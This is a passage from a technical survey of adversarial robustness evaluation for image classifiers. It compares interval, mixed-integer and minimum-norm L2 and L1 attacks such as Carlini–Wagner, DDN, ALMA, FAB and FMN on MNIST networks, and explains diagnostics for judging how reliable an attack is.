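3. After repeating these steps a fixed number of times, it runs ordinary PGD from the point it has reached.

The bounds are too loose to be useful over a large region, and over a very small one they give little more information than the ordinary gradient. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on three PGD-trained MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, using 1,024 test images. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

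| Network | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 39.2 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Five hidden layers | 34.4 | 32.2 | 44.4 |
| Released convolutional network | 7.2 | 7.3 | 11.6 |

On the first two networks, all the attacks had the same running time, so those gains are good evidence that the bounds help. (The paper gives an average relative gain over PGD of 47%, but its figure for the second network is the gain over Carlini–Wagner. The correct average is about 45%.)

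The interval attack's result on the convolutional network released by Madry and colleagues is less impressive than it looks. One run of Square Attack on the full test set gives an error rate of 11.44%, practically the same as the interval attack's. For this network, the extra information from the bounds appears to help the attack about as much as a few thousand random guesses would.

But more restarts don't always help. Wang and colleagues took two images on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded, and ran both attacks from 100,000 random starting points. PGD failed every time, while the interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of them. Two images selected this way aren't evidence of how common such cases are, but they do show that an image can be vulnerable even after a very large number of restarts fail.

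Mixed-integer programming can give a definite answer. It describes the network exactly, using linear inequalities and variables that can only be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, output h and switch a, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1.

These constraints force h = z if a = 1 and h = 0 if a = 0. A solver then looks for the permitted image with the smallest lead. If that lead is positive, the solver has proved the original image robust, and if it is negative, the solver has found an adversarial example.

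The small network from earlier needs only one switch, because h₁ is always on. With h₂ on, the lead is 2x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1 at a budget of 0.1. With h₂ off, x₁ can't exceed x₂, and the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.3 at the same budget. The smallest possible lead is therefore 0.1, and because it is positive, the image has an exact proof at this budget. At a budget of 0.2, the same calculation gives a lead of −0.1 at (0.6, 0.3), which is an adversarial example.

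A network with n undecided units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of switches, so checking each one is impossible for large networks. Branch-and-bound methods avoid most of this work by fixing one switch at a time, computing a bound for each branch and discarding any branch where the bound rules out an error. Tight interval bounds leave fewer units undecided at the start and let the solver discard branches earlier.

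Gowal and colleagues checked each image with a solver, using a formulation by Tjeng and colleagues and a limit of ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a simpler linear program, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error. The method worked well on networks trained with IBP, but on PGD-trained networks it proved nothing useful within the time limit. They also showed a small network that still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts at a budget of 0.1, although an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

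AutoAttack failed on each of the IBP network's 88 undecided images, and the solver failed to prove them safe. For each image, the solver either found an adversarial example that all four attacks had missed or ran out of time. The published certified accuracy doesn't separate these cases, but the individual solver results would.

For the CROWN-IBP network, an evaluator could run the solver on only the 64 undecided images. At ten minutes each, that would take less than 11 hours on one machine, compared with up to 69 days for the whole test set.

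## ℓ2 attacks on MNIST: the Carlini-Wagner failure on CROWN-IBP

A certificate for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 also covers ℓ2 changes, but only up to a norm of 0.3. To test a CROWN-IBP network against larger ℓ2 changes, evaluators have to rely on attacks, which can disagree widely. On one such network, the Carlini–Wagner attack, long a standard choice for ℓ2, found adversarial examples for 2.61% of the test images. Another gradient-based attack found them for 99.27%, and for half of the images it needed a change with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.97.

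### The four networks

In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) introduced an attack called ALMA and compared it with older ones. The 2021 revision of the paper covers four MNIST networks:

- an undefended network with ordinary training;
- a network with the same architecture and adversarial training on ℓ2 examples from an attack called DDN;
- another network with that architecture, trained with TRADES for ℓ∞ robustness;
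- the large version of the CROWN-IBP network, trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4.

Rony and colleagues ran every attack on all 10,000 test images. Nearly all of the attacks are minimum-norm attacks, so they report a success rate and a median perturbation size for each. They count a failure as an infinite perturbation, so an attack that succeeds on fewer than half of the images has no finite median.

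### How the attacks search for a short perturbation

A minimum-norm attack has two conflicting aims, to make the network err and to keep the change short. Carlini and Wagner (2017) combined them in a single quantity,

‖x̃ − x‖₂² + C · max( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ, 0 ),

where x̃ is the perturbed image. The second term is the true class's lead over its closest rival, and it drops to zero once the network errs. The weight C sets how much the lead matters compared with the distance. The attack works as follows:

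1. It describes each pixel by a new variable w, with x̃ = (tanh w + 1)/2. Any value of w gives a pixel between 0 and 1, so the attack never has to clip.
2. Starting from the clean image, it minimises the sum with Adam, an optimiser that divides each variable's gradient by its recent size.
3. If it found an error, it lowers C to get a shorter change. If it found none, it raises C. Then it starts again from the clean image.

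A budget of "9 × 1,000" means nine values of C, with up to 1,000 iterations for each. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success with their attacks, including on networks protected by defensive distillation.

The best C is hard to guess. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, a factor of about 65,000. Their attack, DDN, has no such weight. It chooses the direction of the change and its length separately:

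1. It starts from the clean image with a target length of 1.
2. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, rescales it to a fixed length and adds it to the current change. This step length is 1 at first and shrinks to 0.01 by the last iteration.
3. If the current image already fools the network, it lowers the target length by 5%. Otherwise it raises it by 5%.
4. It rescales the whole change to exactly the target length and clips the pixels.

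DDN returns the shortest successful change it has found. The 5% factor lets 100 iterations reach the smallest change that an image file can store, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, or one and a half grey levels in a single pixel. The rule also increases the target length when the attack fails, from 1 to 2.65 after 20 failures in a row.

ALMA goes back to a weighted sum but adjusts the weight during a single run. It measures the true class's lead, c, by reversing the sign of the scale-free DLR loss, so c is positive while the network is right. ALMA minimises the distance plus a penalty P(c), which is μc + μρc² + ρ²c³/6 for positive c and μc/(1 − ρc) for negative c. At each iteration, it moves μ part of the way towards the slope of P at the current c, which raises μ while the attack is failing and lowers it while the attack is succeeding. For example, with μ = ρ = 1 and c = 0.5, the slope is 2.125,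 and in a run of 1,000 iterations the new μ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.125 = 1.11. At c = −0.5, the slope is 0.44 and μ falls to 0.94.

The smoothing helped on one image, where ALMA found a change of length 1.71 with it and 2.13 without it. If ALMA has found no error and the lead has hardly improved over ten iterations, it also raises ρ by 20%, which makes the penalty steeper. It sets its initial step size so that the first step has a length of 0.1, however small the gradient is.

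*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) builds on an older attack, DeepFool, which treats the lead m as a linear function of the image. If m were linear, the nearest error would lie at a distance of m/‖∇m‖, so DeepFool takes a step of that length and repeats until the network errs. The error it finds is often not the nearest one, so SuperDeepFool adds a correction. It computes the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes at the point DeepFool reached, and keeps only the part of the total change that lies along this direction.

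Suppose the clean image is at (0, 0), the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1, and DeepFool has reached it at (1, 0.75), a change of length 1.25. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is (1, 0), so the correction shortens the change to (1, 0), which has length 1. On a real network the boundary curves, and the correction may return the image to its correct class. If it does, SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool from there and corrects again.

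Evaluators can use the same geometry to check an attack's result without running a second attack. The shortest change that reaches a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so its cosine similarity with the gradient there should be 1. On a large undefended CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured 0.21 for DeepFool and 0.80 for SuperDeepFool. A high value doesn't prove that a change is the shortest, because changes to other nearby points on a curved boundary can also meet it at a right angle.

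### One attack fails on one network

The table gives success rates in per cent, followed by the median ℓ2 perturbation. It also includes FAB and targeted APGD, both from AutoAttack. APGD needs a fixed budget, so Rony and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which it succeeded on each image.

| Attack and iterations | Undefended | DDN-trained | TRADES | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | 99.98, 1.35 | 99.96, 2.76 | 99.99, 3.32 | 2.61, none |
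| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 99.77, 1.35 | 99.59, 2.69 | 99.97, 2.28 | 2.63, none |
| DDN, 100 | 100, 1.39 | 100, 2.74 | 99.69, 2.17 | 94.34, 1.46 |
| DDN, 1,000 | 100, 1.37 | 100, 2.66 | 100, 1.91 | 99.27, 0.97 |
| FAB, 100 | 100, 1.37 | 100, 2.74 | 99.88, 1.77 | 99.98, 5.19 |
| FAB, 1,000 | 100, 1.36 | 100, 2.71 | 99.90, 1.74 | 99.98, 3.34 |
| Targeted APGD | 100, 1.31 | 100, 2.58 | 100, 3.36 | 99.94, 3.57 |
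| ALMA, 100 | 100, 1.38 | 100, 2.68 | 100, 1.74 | 98.90, 4.96 |
| ALMA, 1,000 | 100, 1.32 | 100, 2.59 | 100, 1.55 | 100, 1.26 |

Carlini–Wagner's 2.61% success rate on CROWN-IBP probably overstates how well the attack works. Images that the network already misclassifies count as successes with a change of length zero, and the CROWN-IBP networks in the previous section misclassified 1.6% to 1.8% of clean images. If this network is similar, the attack succeeded on only about 1% of the images it had to change. Running ten times as many iterations added two successes out of 10,000 images.

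The attack had no limit on the size of the change, so its failure is one of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. An evaluator who trusted the attack would have reported an accuracy of at least 97.39% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.97, where DDN reduces accuracy to 50%.

In the ALMA paper's summary table, Carlini–Wagner has a success rate of 40.19%, which is far from its rate on any of the four networks. This figure is the geometric mean, (99.98 × 99.96 × 99.99 × 2.61)^(1/4), so the 2.61% rate on CROWN-IBP lowers it sharply even though the other three rates are almost perfect. The arithmetic mean, 75.6%, would have been no more informative. The caption mentions that the attack fails on CROWN-IBP, but a reader who compared only the averages would think that Carlini–Wagner is a mediocre attack on all four networks.

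Averaging also hides a difference between the two best attacks. With 1,000 iterations each, DDN and ALMA have the same mean of medians, 1.61, but DDN finds clearly smaller perturbations on CROWN-IBP, while ALMA finds smaller ones on the other three networks.

On CROWN-IBP, DDN's median ℓ2 perturbation is 23% smaller than ALMA's, although ALMA succeeds on 100% of images and DDN on 99.27%. The 73 images DDN missed matter only when evaluating robustness at very large perturbation budgets. FAB also has a higher success rate than DDN, but its median perturbation is more than three times as large as DDN's.

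### Why this doesn't contradict the certificate

Zhang and colleagues certified about 93% of the test images for their best CROWN-IBP network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.97 is compatible with that result because a small ℓ2 perturbation can change a few pixels by a large amount. For example, raising two black pixels by 0.68 each gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.96. Both changes far exceed the ℓ∞ budget, so the certificate doesn't apply.

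The certificate covers a shift of 0.3 in all 784 pixels, which has an ℓ2 length of 8.4. A CROWN-IBP network can therefore provably resist some changes of length 8.4 and fail on others of length 0.97. On a certified image, every adversarial example must change at least one pixel by more than 0.3, so its ℓ2 length must also exceed 0.3. If an ℓ2 attack produced an apparent adversarial example with a shorter change, either the attack or the proof would contain a mistake.

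In ℓ2, this CROWN-IBP network is probably less robust than the undefended one. The median perturbation needed to fool it is at most 0.97, while no attack achieved a median below 1.31 on the undefended network. Schott and colleagues found something similar for the PGD-trained MNIST network, which could be fooled by changing fewer pixels than an undefended network required.

### The ranking depends on the attack

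Carlini–Wagner's failure on CROWN-IBP is easier to notice than its weakness on the TRADES network, which the success rate doesn't reveal. The attack succeeded on 99.99% of the images for TRADES, but its median ℓ2 perturbation norm with 9 × 1,000 iterations was 3.32, more than twice ALMA's 1.55.

That is enough to reverse a comparison between two defences. Under Carlini–Wagner, the TRADES network looks more robust than the DDN-trained one, with a median of 3.32 against 2.76. Under ALMA it is far less robust, with a median of 1.55 against 2.59. The undefended network's median is 1.32, not much lower than that of TRADES. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the TRADES network still classifies more than half of the images correctly under Carlini–Wagner, but fewer than half under ALMA.

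More iterations corrected Carlini–Wagner's ranking. With 9 × 10,000 iterations, its median on the TRADES network fell to 2.28, below the 2.69 it found on the DDN-trained network. Targeted APGD got the order wrong even though it used about 14,000 forward and backward passes per image, compared with ALMA's 1,000. It ranked CROWN-IBP first, followed by TRADES, the DDN-trained network and the undefended network. DDN with 1,000 iterations ranked the DDN-trained network first and CROWN-IBP last, behind the undefended network.

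Each of the shorter perturbations is a real adversarial example, so the TRADES network's true median can't be above 1.55. The DDN-trained network's true median could in principle also be lower than measured, since attacks give only upper bounds. But its medians under six quite different attacks, including two from AutoAttack, lie between 2.58 and 2.76, and there is no sign that all six missed shorter perturbations.

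In the DDN paper, Rony and colleagues also evaluated a DDN-trained MNIST network on the first 1,000 test images. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation found by Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool or DDN. The median ℓ2 norm of these perturbations was 2.55, close to ALMA's result.

### SuperDeepFool on the same kind of network

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later ran SuperDeepFool on a CROWN-IBP network that is probably the same one. It succeeded on every image, with a median ℓ2 perturbation of 1.37 and an average of 52 gradient computations per image. ALMA used 1,000 to reach a median of 1.26. Plain DeepFool used 43, but its median was 5.31 and it succeeded on 93.4% of the images, so SuperDeepFool's correction step made a very large difference for little extra computation.

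Carlini–Wagner failed again, with a success rate of 4.63% after about 90,000 gradient computations. This supports the earlier result but isn't quite independent of it, because Jérôme Rony, lead author of the ALMA paper, provided code and models.

The SuperDeepFool comparison has a misleading entry for DDN with 1,000 iterations, which lists a success rate of 99.27% and a median of 1.46. In the ALMA study, 99.27% is the rate for 1,000 iterations, but 1.46 is the median for 100. The median for 1,000 is 0.97. The entries for ALMA and FAB match the ALMA paper to the last digit, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues may have copied these rows instead of rerunning the attacks.

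On this network, SuperDeepFool is faster than DDN, but its median change is 41% larger. The mistake makes its changes appear smaller than DDN's (1.37 against 1.46).

### Why Carlini–Wagner fails

Neither study tests the cause of the failure. The only explanation with direct evidence against it is that the attack needed more iterations. Running ten times as many made practically no difference on CROWN-IBP, which suggests the attack was stuck rather than slow. On the TRADES network, where the attack was slow, the same increase lowered the median by almost a third.

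A saturated loss is also an unlikely cause. Carlini–Wagner computes its loss directly from the logits, so softmax saturation can't round its gradient to zero. DDN uses cross-entropy, which can saturate, and still succeeded.

The failure is what we would expect if small changes to the clean image had no effect on the true class's lead. The gradient of the lead would then be zero at the start of the attack. The gradient of the squared distance, 2(x̃ − x), is also zero there because the attack starts at x̃ = x. Their weighted sum would be zero for every C, so Adam would never change the image, and more iterations or other values of C would not help. IBP training could produce such flat regions because it can tighten its bounds by switching units off.

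DeepFool's results are strong evidence against the pure form of this explanation. DeepFool also starts from the clean image, and it follows the gradients of the logits, so it could not have taken its first step if those gradients were zero. Yet it succeeded on 93.4% of the images. Even if a few of these were misclassified before the attack, the gradient must have been nonzero on roughly nine images in ten.

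A nonzero gradient can still be very weak. Take a single black pixel and a network whose true class leads by

m(x) = 0.1 − 0.001x − 2.68 · ReLU(x − 0.3),

so that the network errs once x exceeds about 0.337. Below 0.3, Carlini–Wagner minimises x² + C(0.1 − 0.001x), which is smallest at x = 0.0005C. The attack therefore stays below 0.3 unless C is more than 600, almost twenty times the largest best weight in the DDN paper. DDN rescales the gradient, so its first step has a length of 1 however weak the slope is. It turns the pixel white, finds an error immediately and then shortens the change towards 0.337.

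But a weak gradient that points the right way should only delay the Carlini–Wagner attack. If the search starts C at 0.01, as in the DDN paper, and multiplies it by ten after each failure, as common implementations do, C reaches 1,000 on the sixth of nine tries, which would be enough in this example.

**The change of variables** makes black and white pixels harder to change. A pixel changes with w at a rate of 2x̃(1 − x̃), which is zero at both extremes. A black pixel would also need w = −∞, so implementations shrink the pixel range slightly to keep w finite. If they shrink it by one part in a million, a black pixel starts at w = −7.25, where a small change in w changes the pixel by a millionth as much.

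Adam compensates for most of this by dividing each gradient by its recent size, so the gradients matter less than the formula suggests in their unnormalised form, although this fails when they are extremely small. Adam also limits how fast w can move. At a learning rate of 0.01, w changes by about 0.01 per iteration, so a black pixel needs around 700 iterations to reach 0.337. That is most of a 1,000-iteration run, but a 10,000-iteration run is easily long enough. The change of variables can't be the whole explanation, because Carlini–Wagner used it on the same images against the other three networks and succeeded on over 99% of them.

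Perhaps the most plausible remaining explanation is that Carlini–Wagner gets stuck near the start. Following the gradient from a clean image may lead to a point where the correct class's margin is slightly smaller but the network still classifies the image correctly. Carlini–Wagner moves in small steps and could stay there, even with a large C. DDN can escape because its early steps are long and it keeps increasing its target perturbation length until it finds an error. DeepFool can escape because dividing by a small gradient produces a very long step, which would also explain its poor median.

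In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) similarly conjecture that attacks like Carlini–Wagner "might get stuck" in regions far from the boundary between classes. Their own attack avoids those regions. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from an image that the network assigns to another class, but it uses gradients to follow the boundary towards the clean image. The gradient only has to describe the boundary nearby, where it is more likely to be useful.

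The table gives median ℓ2 perturbations from the paper's experiments. Carlini–Wagner was run with up to 96 combinations of settings, so its results here aren't due to careless use of the defaults.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Boundary-following attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, polytope-trained | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
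| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack still found errors on most images when run against the polytope-trained network, which was also trained with a certified method. Certified training alone therefore doesn't make the attack fail, so the cause must be something more specific to CROWN-IBP or to this particular CROWN-IBP network.

A badly chosen learning rate could also explain the failure. Brendel and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by a factor of ten from its best value reduced Carlini–Wagner's performance by almost half, and that larger changes made the attack fail completely. The ALMA study uses a single configuration at each iteration budget, so it does not rule this out.

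It is also unclear what DDN does on any images where the gradient is exactly zero. Its published algorithm divides the gradient by its length, which here means dividing zero by zero, and gives no rule for this case. An implementation that substituted a random direction would escape a flat region by random search, so its success there would not be due to fixed-length steps.

Measuring the gradient at the clean images would show how often this happens. To find out why Carlini–Wagner fails, an evaluator could then change one part of the attack at a time, by starting it from a random point, raising its learning rate, or replacing the change of variables with clipping.

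### The spread of medians as a diagnostic

On a network that is easy to attack, different attacks should find changes of roughly the same length. The next table gives the shortest and longest median lengths in the ALMA study for each network. These include results from FMN, which extends DDN to other norms. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 1,000 test images.

| Network | Shortest median | Longest median | Ratio |
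|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.31 | 1.53 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, DDN-trained | 2.58 | 2.76 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 1.55 | 3.36 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | 0.97 | 5.19 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.1 |

The ratio for the undefended CIFAR-10 network means little, because the medians differ by only 0.03 and are so small that rounding to two decimals affects the ratio. The ratio for CROWN-IBP leaves out Carlini–Wagner, which has no median on that network. Some of the spread for CROWN-IBP comes from attacks with only 100 iterations. Without them its ratio falls to 3.7, which is still by far the largest.

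Training for one norm and attacking in another doesn't seem to be enough to make attacks disagree widely. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network has a ratio of 1.1 under ℓ2 attacks, while the two ℓ∞-trained MNIST networks have the largest ratios in the table. This fits the earlier evidence that ℓ∞ training on MNIST, with its large perturbation budget and nearly black-and-white pixels, produces networks whose gradients don't guide ℓ2 attacks well.

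A single weak attack can also cause a wide spread, so the spread alone doesn't prove masking. On an undefended ImageNet network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a median of 0.31 with DeepFool and 0.09 with SuperDeepFool, a ratio of 3.4. Ratios are therefore comparable only between networks tested with the same attacks. The ALMA study used the same attacks on every network within each dataset, and the attacks that disagree widely on CROWN-IBP agree closely on the undefended MNIST network.

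Attacks can also agree closely and still overestimate a network's robustness. In the DDN paper, Carlini–Wagner and DDN found median ℓ2 perturbations of 2.11 and 1.90 on the PGD-trained MNIST network, a ratio of 1.1. Combining them with DeepFool left 67.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Schott and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to 35% at that budget with a set of attacks that included the Boundary Attack, and the attack by Brendel and colleagues later found a median of 1.15.

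Every attack in the ALMA comparison starts at or near the clean image and follows gradients. Rony and colleagues tried to include the boundary-following attack, but its official implementation kept crashing. When it ran, its medians were worse than FAB's. The medians of 1.55 for the TRADES network and 0.97 for the CROWN-IBP network could therefore still be too high.

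## ℓ1 attacks on MNIST: how the iteration budget changes the verdict

The number of iterations can change which network looks most robust. Rony and colleagues also attacked their four MNIST networks in ℓ1, which measures a perturbation by the sum of its absolute pixel changes. With 100 iterations, their attack ALMA found a median perturbation of 27.94 on the CROWN-IBP network, the largest of the four. With 1,000 iterations, it found 5.65, less than the 6.23 it found on the undefended network.

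They compared ALMA with three other attacks, EAD, FAB and FMN, which make different assumptions about the boundary between classes.

### How EAD, FAB and FMN search

A good ℓ1 attack usually concentrates its change on a few pixels, but a plain gradient step alters almost all of them a little. EAD and FMN correct this with soft thresholding, which shrinks every pixel's change by a fixed amount and sets changes smaller than that amount to zero. For example, shrinking changes of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.05 by 0.1 leaves 0.4, −0.2 and 0.

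**EAD**, the elastic-net attack, is the ℓ1 relative of Carlini–Wagner. It adds an ℓ1 term to the same weighted sum of the true class's lead and the squared distance:

C · max(lead, 0) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

After each gradient step, the elastic-net attack (EAD) applies soft thresholding, with β setting the amount. Like Carlini–Wagner, it restarts for each of nine values of C. It relies on steady descent from the clean image ending just across the decision boundary for some C.

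**FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, assumes that the boundary is nearly flat close to the current image. Each iteration works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient of every class's logit and uses them to estimate which class boundary is nearest.
2. It treats that boundary as flat and finds the closest point on it twice, once from the current image and once from the clean image, keeping all pixels between 0 and 1.
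3. It moves to a weighted average of the two points, or slightly beyond.
4. If the new image fools the network, it records the image and moves part of the way back towards the clean one.

In ℓ1, the smallest change that crosses a flat boundary is to move the pixel with the steepest slope as far as it will go, then the next steepest, until the boundary is reached. Suppose the correct class leads by 1, and turning three black pixels white would lower that lead by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. FAB turns the first pixel white and raises the second to 0.4, for a total change of 1.4.

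Thresholded pixels can make this calculation badly wrong. In the one-pixel example used for Carlini–Wagner, the lead of 0.1 falls at a rate of only 0.001 until the pixel passes 0.3. If every black pixel has the same effect, the slopes at the clean image imply that a total change of 100 is needed, so FAB turns 100 pixels white, although raising a single pixel to 0.34 would have been enough. FAB should shorten the change in later iterations, where the slopes are steeper. The example therefore explains how FAB could overshoot at first, but not why the change would stay too large.

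**FMN**, the fast minimum-norm attack, comes from Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. It adjusts a budget ε and the change itself in turn:

1. Until it finds its first error, it sets ε to the size of the current change plus an estimate of the remaining distance. In ℓ1, the estimate is the lead divided by the largest entry of the gradient, so a lead of 2 and a largest entry of 0.4 give 5.
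2. After the first error, it raises or lowers ε by a small percentage at each iteration, as DDN does.
3. It takes a gradient step of a set length. If the change is now larger than ε, it applies just enough soft thresholding to bring it back to ε, and then it clips the pixels.

The step length and the percentage both shrink to almost nothing by the last iteration. They shrink ten times as fast in a run of 100 iterations as in a run of 1,000, so the shorter run isn't the same as the first tenth of the longer one. FMN relies on the gradient to lead from the clean image to the boundary, and then on repeatedly crossing the boundary to move the image along it to a closer point. Pintor and colleagues suspect that flat regions and noisy gradients around clean images hinder FMN's first steps on some robust networks.

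### Results on the four networks

The table gives success rates in per cent, followed by the median ℓ1 perturbation.

| Attack and iterations | Undefended | DDN-trained | TRADES | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, 9 × 100 | 100, 8.41 | 100, 17.41 | 100, 14.80 | 89.17, 106.95 |
| EAD, 9 × 1,000 | 100, 7.90 | 100, 16.35 | 100, 12.15 | 91.32, 86.45 |
| FAB, 100 | 100, 6.31 | 100, 16.53 | 99.22, 36.60 | 99.99, 147.79 |
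| FAB, 1,000 | 100, 6.20 | 100, 15.42 | 99.35, 32.37 | 99.99, 110.96 |
| FMN, 100 | 95.02, 6.50 | 99.97, 16.09 | 50.30, 42.02 | 49.89, none |
| FMN, 1,000 | 95.19, 6.39 | 99.97, 15.67 | 98.30, 8.28 | 88.36, 3.50 |
| ALMA, 100 | 100, 6.77 | 100, 14.73 | 100, 6.16 | 99.59, 27.94 |
| ALMA, 1,000 | 100, 6.23 | 100, 14.02 | 100, 5.32 | 100, 5.65 |

On the undefended and DDN-trained networks, ten times as many iterations lowered the median perturbation sizes by at most 8%. On the other two networks, the extra iterations could change the ranking. Under FMN, the TRADES network looks far more robust than the DDN-trained one with 100 iterations (42.02 against 16.09) but far less robust with 1,000 (8.28 against 15.67). At both budgets, the TRADES network looks more robust under FAB and the DDN-trained one looks more robust under ALMA. ALMA's median of 5.32 on the TRADES network shows that FAB's median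 of 32.37 is at least six times too large.

The attacks do different amounts of work per iteration. FAB computes ten gradients per iteration on MNIST, one for each class, so it takes 10,000 gradients to run 1,000 iterations, while FMN and ALMA take 1,000. With 1,000 gradients each, the medians on the TRADES network are 36.60 for FAB, 8.28 for FMN and 5.32 for ALMA.

### Reading the success rate and the median together

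FAB succeeded on 99.99% of images on the CROWN-IBP network, but its median ℓ1 perturbation of 110.96 is almost twenty times ALMA's. The average MNIST pixel has a brightness of about 0.13, so the pixels of a typical image add up to roughly 100, and a change of FAB's size is large enough to erase the digit. An attack that turned every image black would succeed about 90% of the time, because the network has to assign the black image to one of the ten digits. Its median perturbation would be roughly 100, slightly smaller than FAB's.

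With 100 iterations on CROWN-IBP, FMN succeeded on 4,989 of the 10,000 images, just under half. Failures count as infinitely large perturbations, so the median perturbation size is not finite. About a dozen more successes would have made it finite.

In its short run on TRADES, FMN succeeded on 5,030 images. Its median perturbation size, 42.02, is therefore about the 5,000th smallest, and only about 30 successful perturbations were larger. Most of the successful ones may have been much smaller. In general, if an attack succeeds on a share s of the images, its median is larger than a share 0.5/s of its successful perturbations. That share is 99.4% for FMN's short run on TRADES, 56.6% for its long run on CROWN-IBP, and 50% for an attack that never fails.

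FMN's median of 3.50 on CROWN-IBP is the lowest in that column. Its 1,164 failures don't weaken it as an upper bound, because failures can only raise the median. At least half of the images have an adversarial example within 3.50. If evaluators left failures out, an attack could lower its median by failing on hard images.

At larger budgets, however, FMN's failures matter. It leaves 11.64% accuracy on this network however large the budget, while ALMA eventually breaks every image. Neither attack gives the true distances, so an evaluator should take the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Here is an invented example with ten images, all of which the network classifies correctly without an attack:

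| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Success | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 3 | 5 | 80 | 100% | 45 |
| Attack B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | fail | fail | fail | 70% | 5.5 |
| Best of both | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 80 | 100% | 4.5 |

Attack A has the better success rate and attack B the better median. At a budget of 5, accuracy is 70% under A and 50% under B, but only 30% under the two combined, because A breaks two images that B misses. An evaluator can't calculate the combined accuracy from the success rates and medians alone, so it helps if authors publish the distance for each image. Even then, the true distance for image 10 could be far below 80, because its only result comes from an attack that often overshoots.

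### What more iterations, restarts and other starting points repair

More iterations help an attack that is still improving when its budget ends. Pintor and colleagues counted the queries FMN needed in ℓ1 to come within 10% of the median perturbation size it reached after 1,000 queries. It needed 21 on an undefended MNIST network and 34 on one trained against ℓ2 attacks, but 363 on the PGD-trained network released by Madry and colleagues and 631 on an IBP network. A budget of 100 iterations is therefore ample for the first two networks but much too small for the others, which is consistent with FMN's poor results in short runs in the ALMA study.

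Some failures persist even with more iterations. On the undefended network in the ALMA study, FMN failed on 498 images with 100 iterations and on 481 with 1,000. FAB's median on CROWN-IBP fell by only a quarter.

Restarts help when the result depends on where the attack begins. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, measured their effect with 1, 10 and 100 random starts. The PDPGD attack minimises the size of the change to the image plus a margin loss, and adjusts their weights as it runs. The loss gains weight while the network still classifies the image correctly, and the size of the change gains weight once the network misclassifies it. Unlike EAD, the attack therefore doesn't have to start again for each weight. For ℓ1, it also uses soft thresholding, with a threshold that depends on the current weights.

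The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of an ℓ∞ adversarially trained network on the first 1,000 MNIST test images under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 5. The network is probably the one Madry and colleagues released, since both have a clean accuracy of 98.53%.

| Attack | 1 start | 10 starts | 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.6 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| FAB | 57.6 | 32.4 | 19.4 |
| PDPGD | 18.2 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

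Restarts fixed much of FAB's weakness but very little of PGD's, so PGD's main problem here can't be an unlucky starting point. A single start of PDPGD did slightly better than 100 starts of FAB, which took about 100,000 gradients per image. On an undefended network at a budget of 4, using 100 starts instead of one lowered accuracy under FAB only from 79.6% to 75.0%. A large gain from restarts is therefore a warning sign, because it means that the attack fails from many starting points.

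With no limit on the budget, the average ℓ1 perturbation on the ℓ∞-trained network was 6.73 for EAD, 3.48 for FAB and 2.32 for PDPGD, the last two with 100 starts. These averages leave out failures, which is harmless here because all three attacks always succeeded. (Matyasko and Chau describe the improvement over FAB as a 50% reduction, but it is 33%. FAB's average is 50% larger than PDPGD's.)

An attack may also fail to find any misclassified point. FMN has an option to avoid this by starting from an image that the network assigns to another class. It uses ten steps of binary search to find a misclassified point closer to the clean image, then continues from there. Flat regions around the clean image can't prevent FMN from finding an adversarial example this way, because it has one before it computes its first gradient, although the perturbation may still be much too large.

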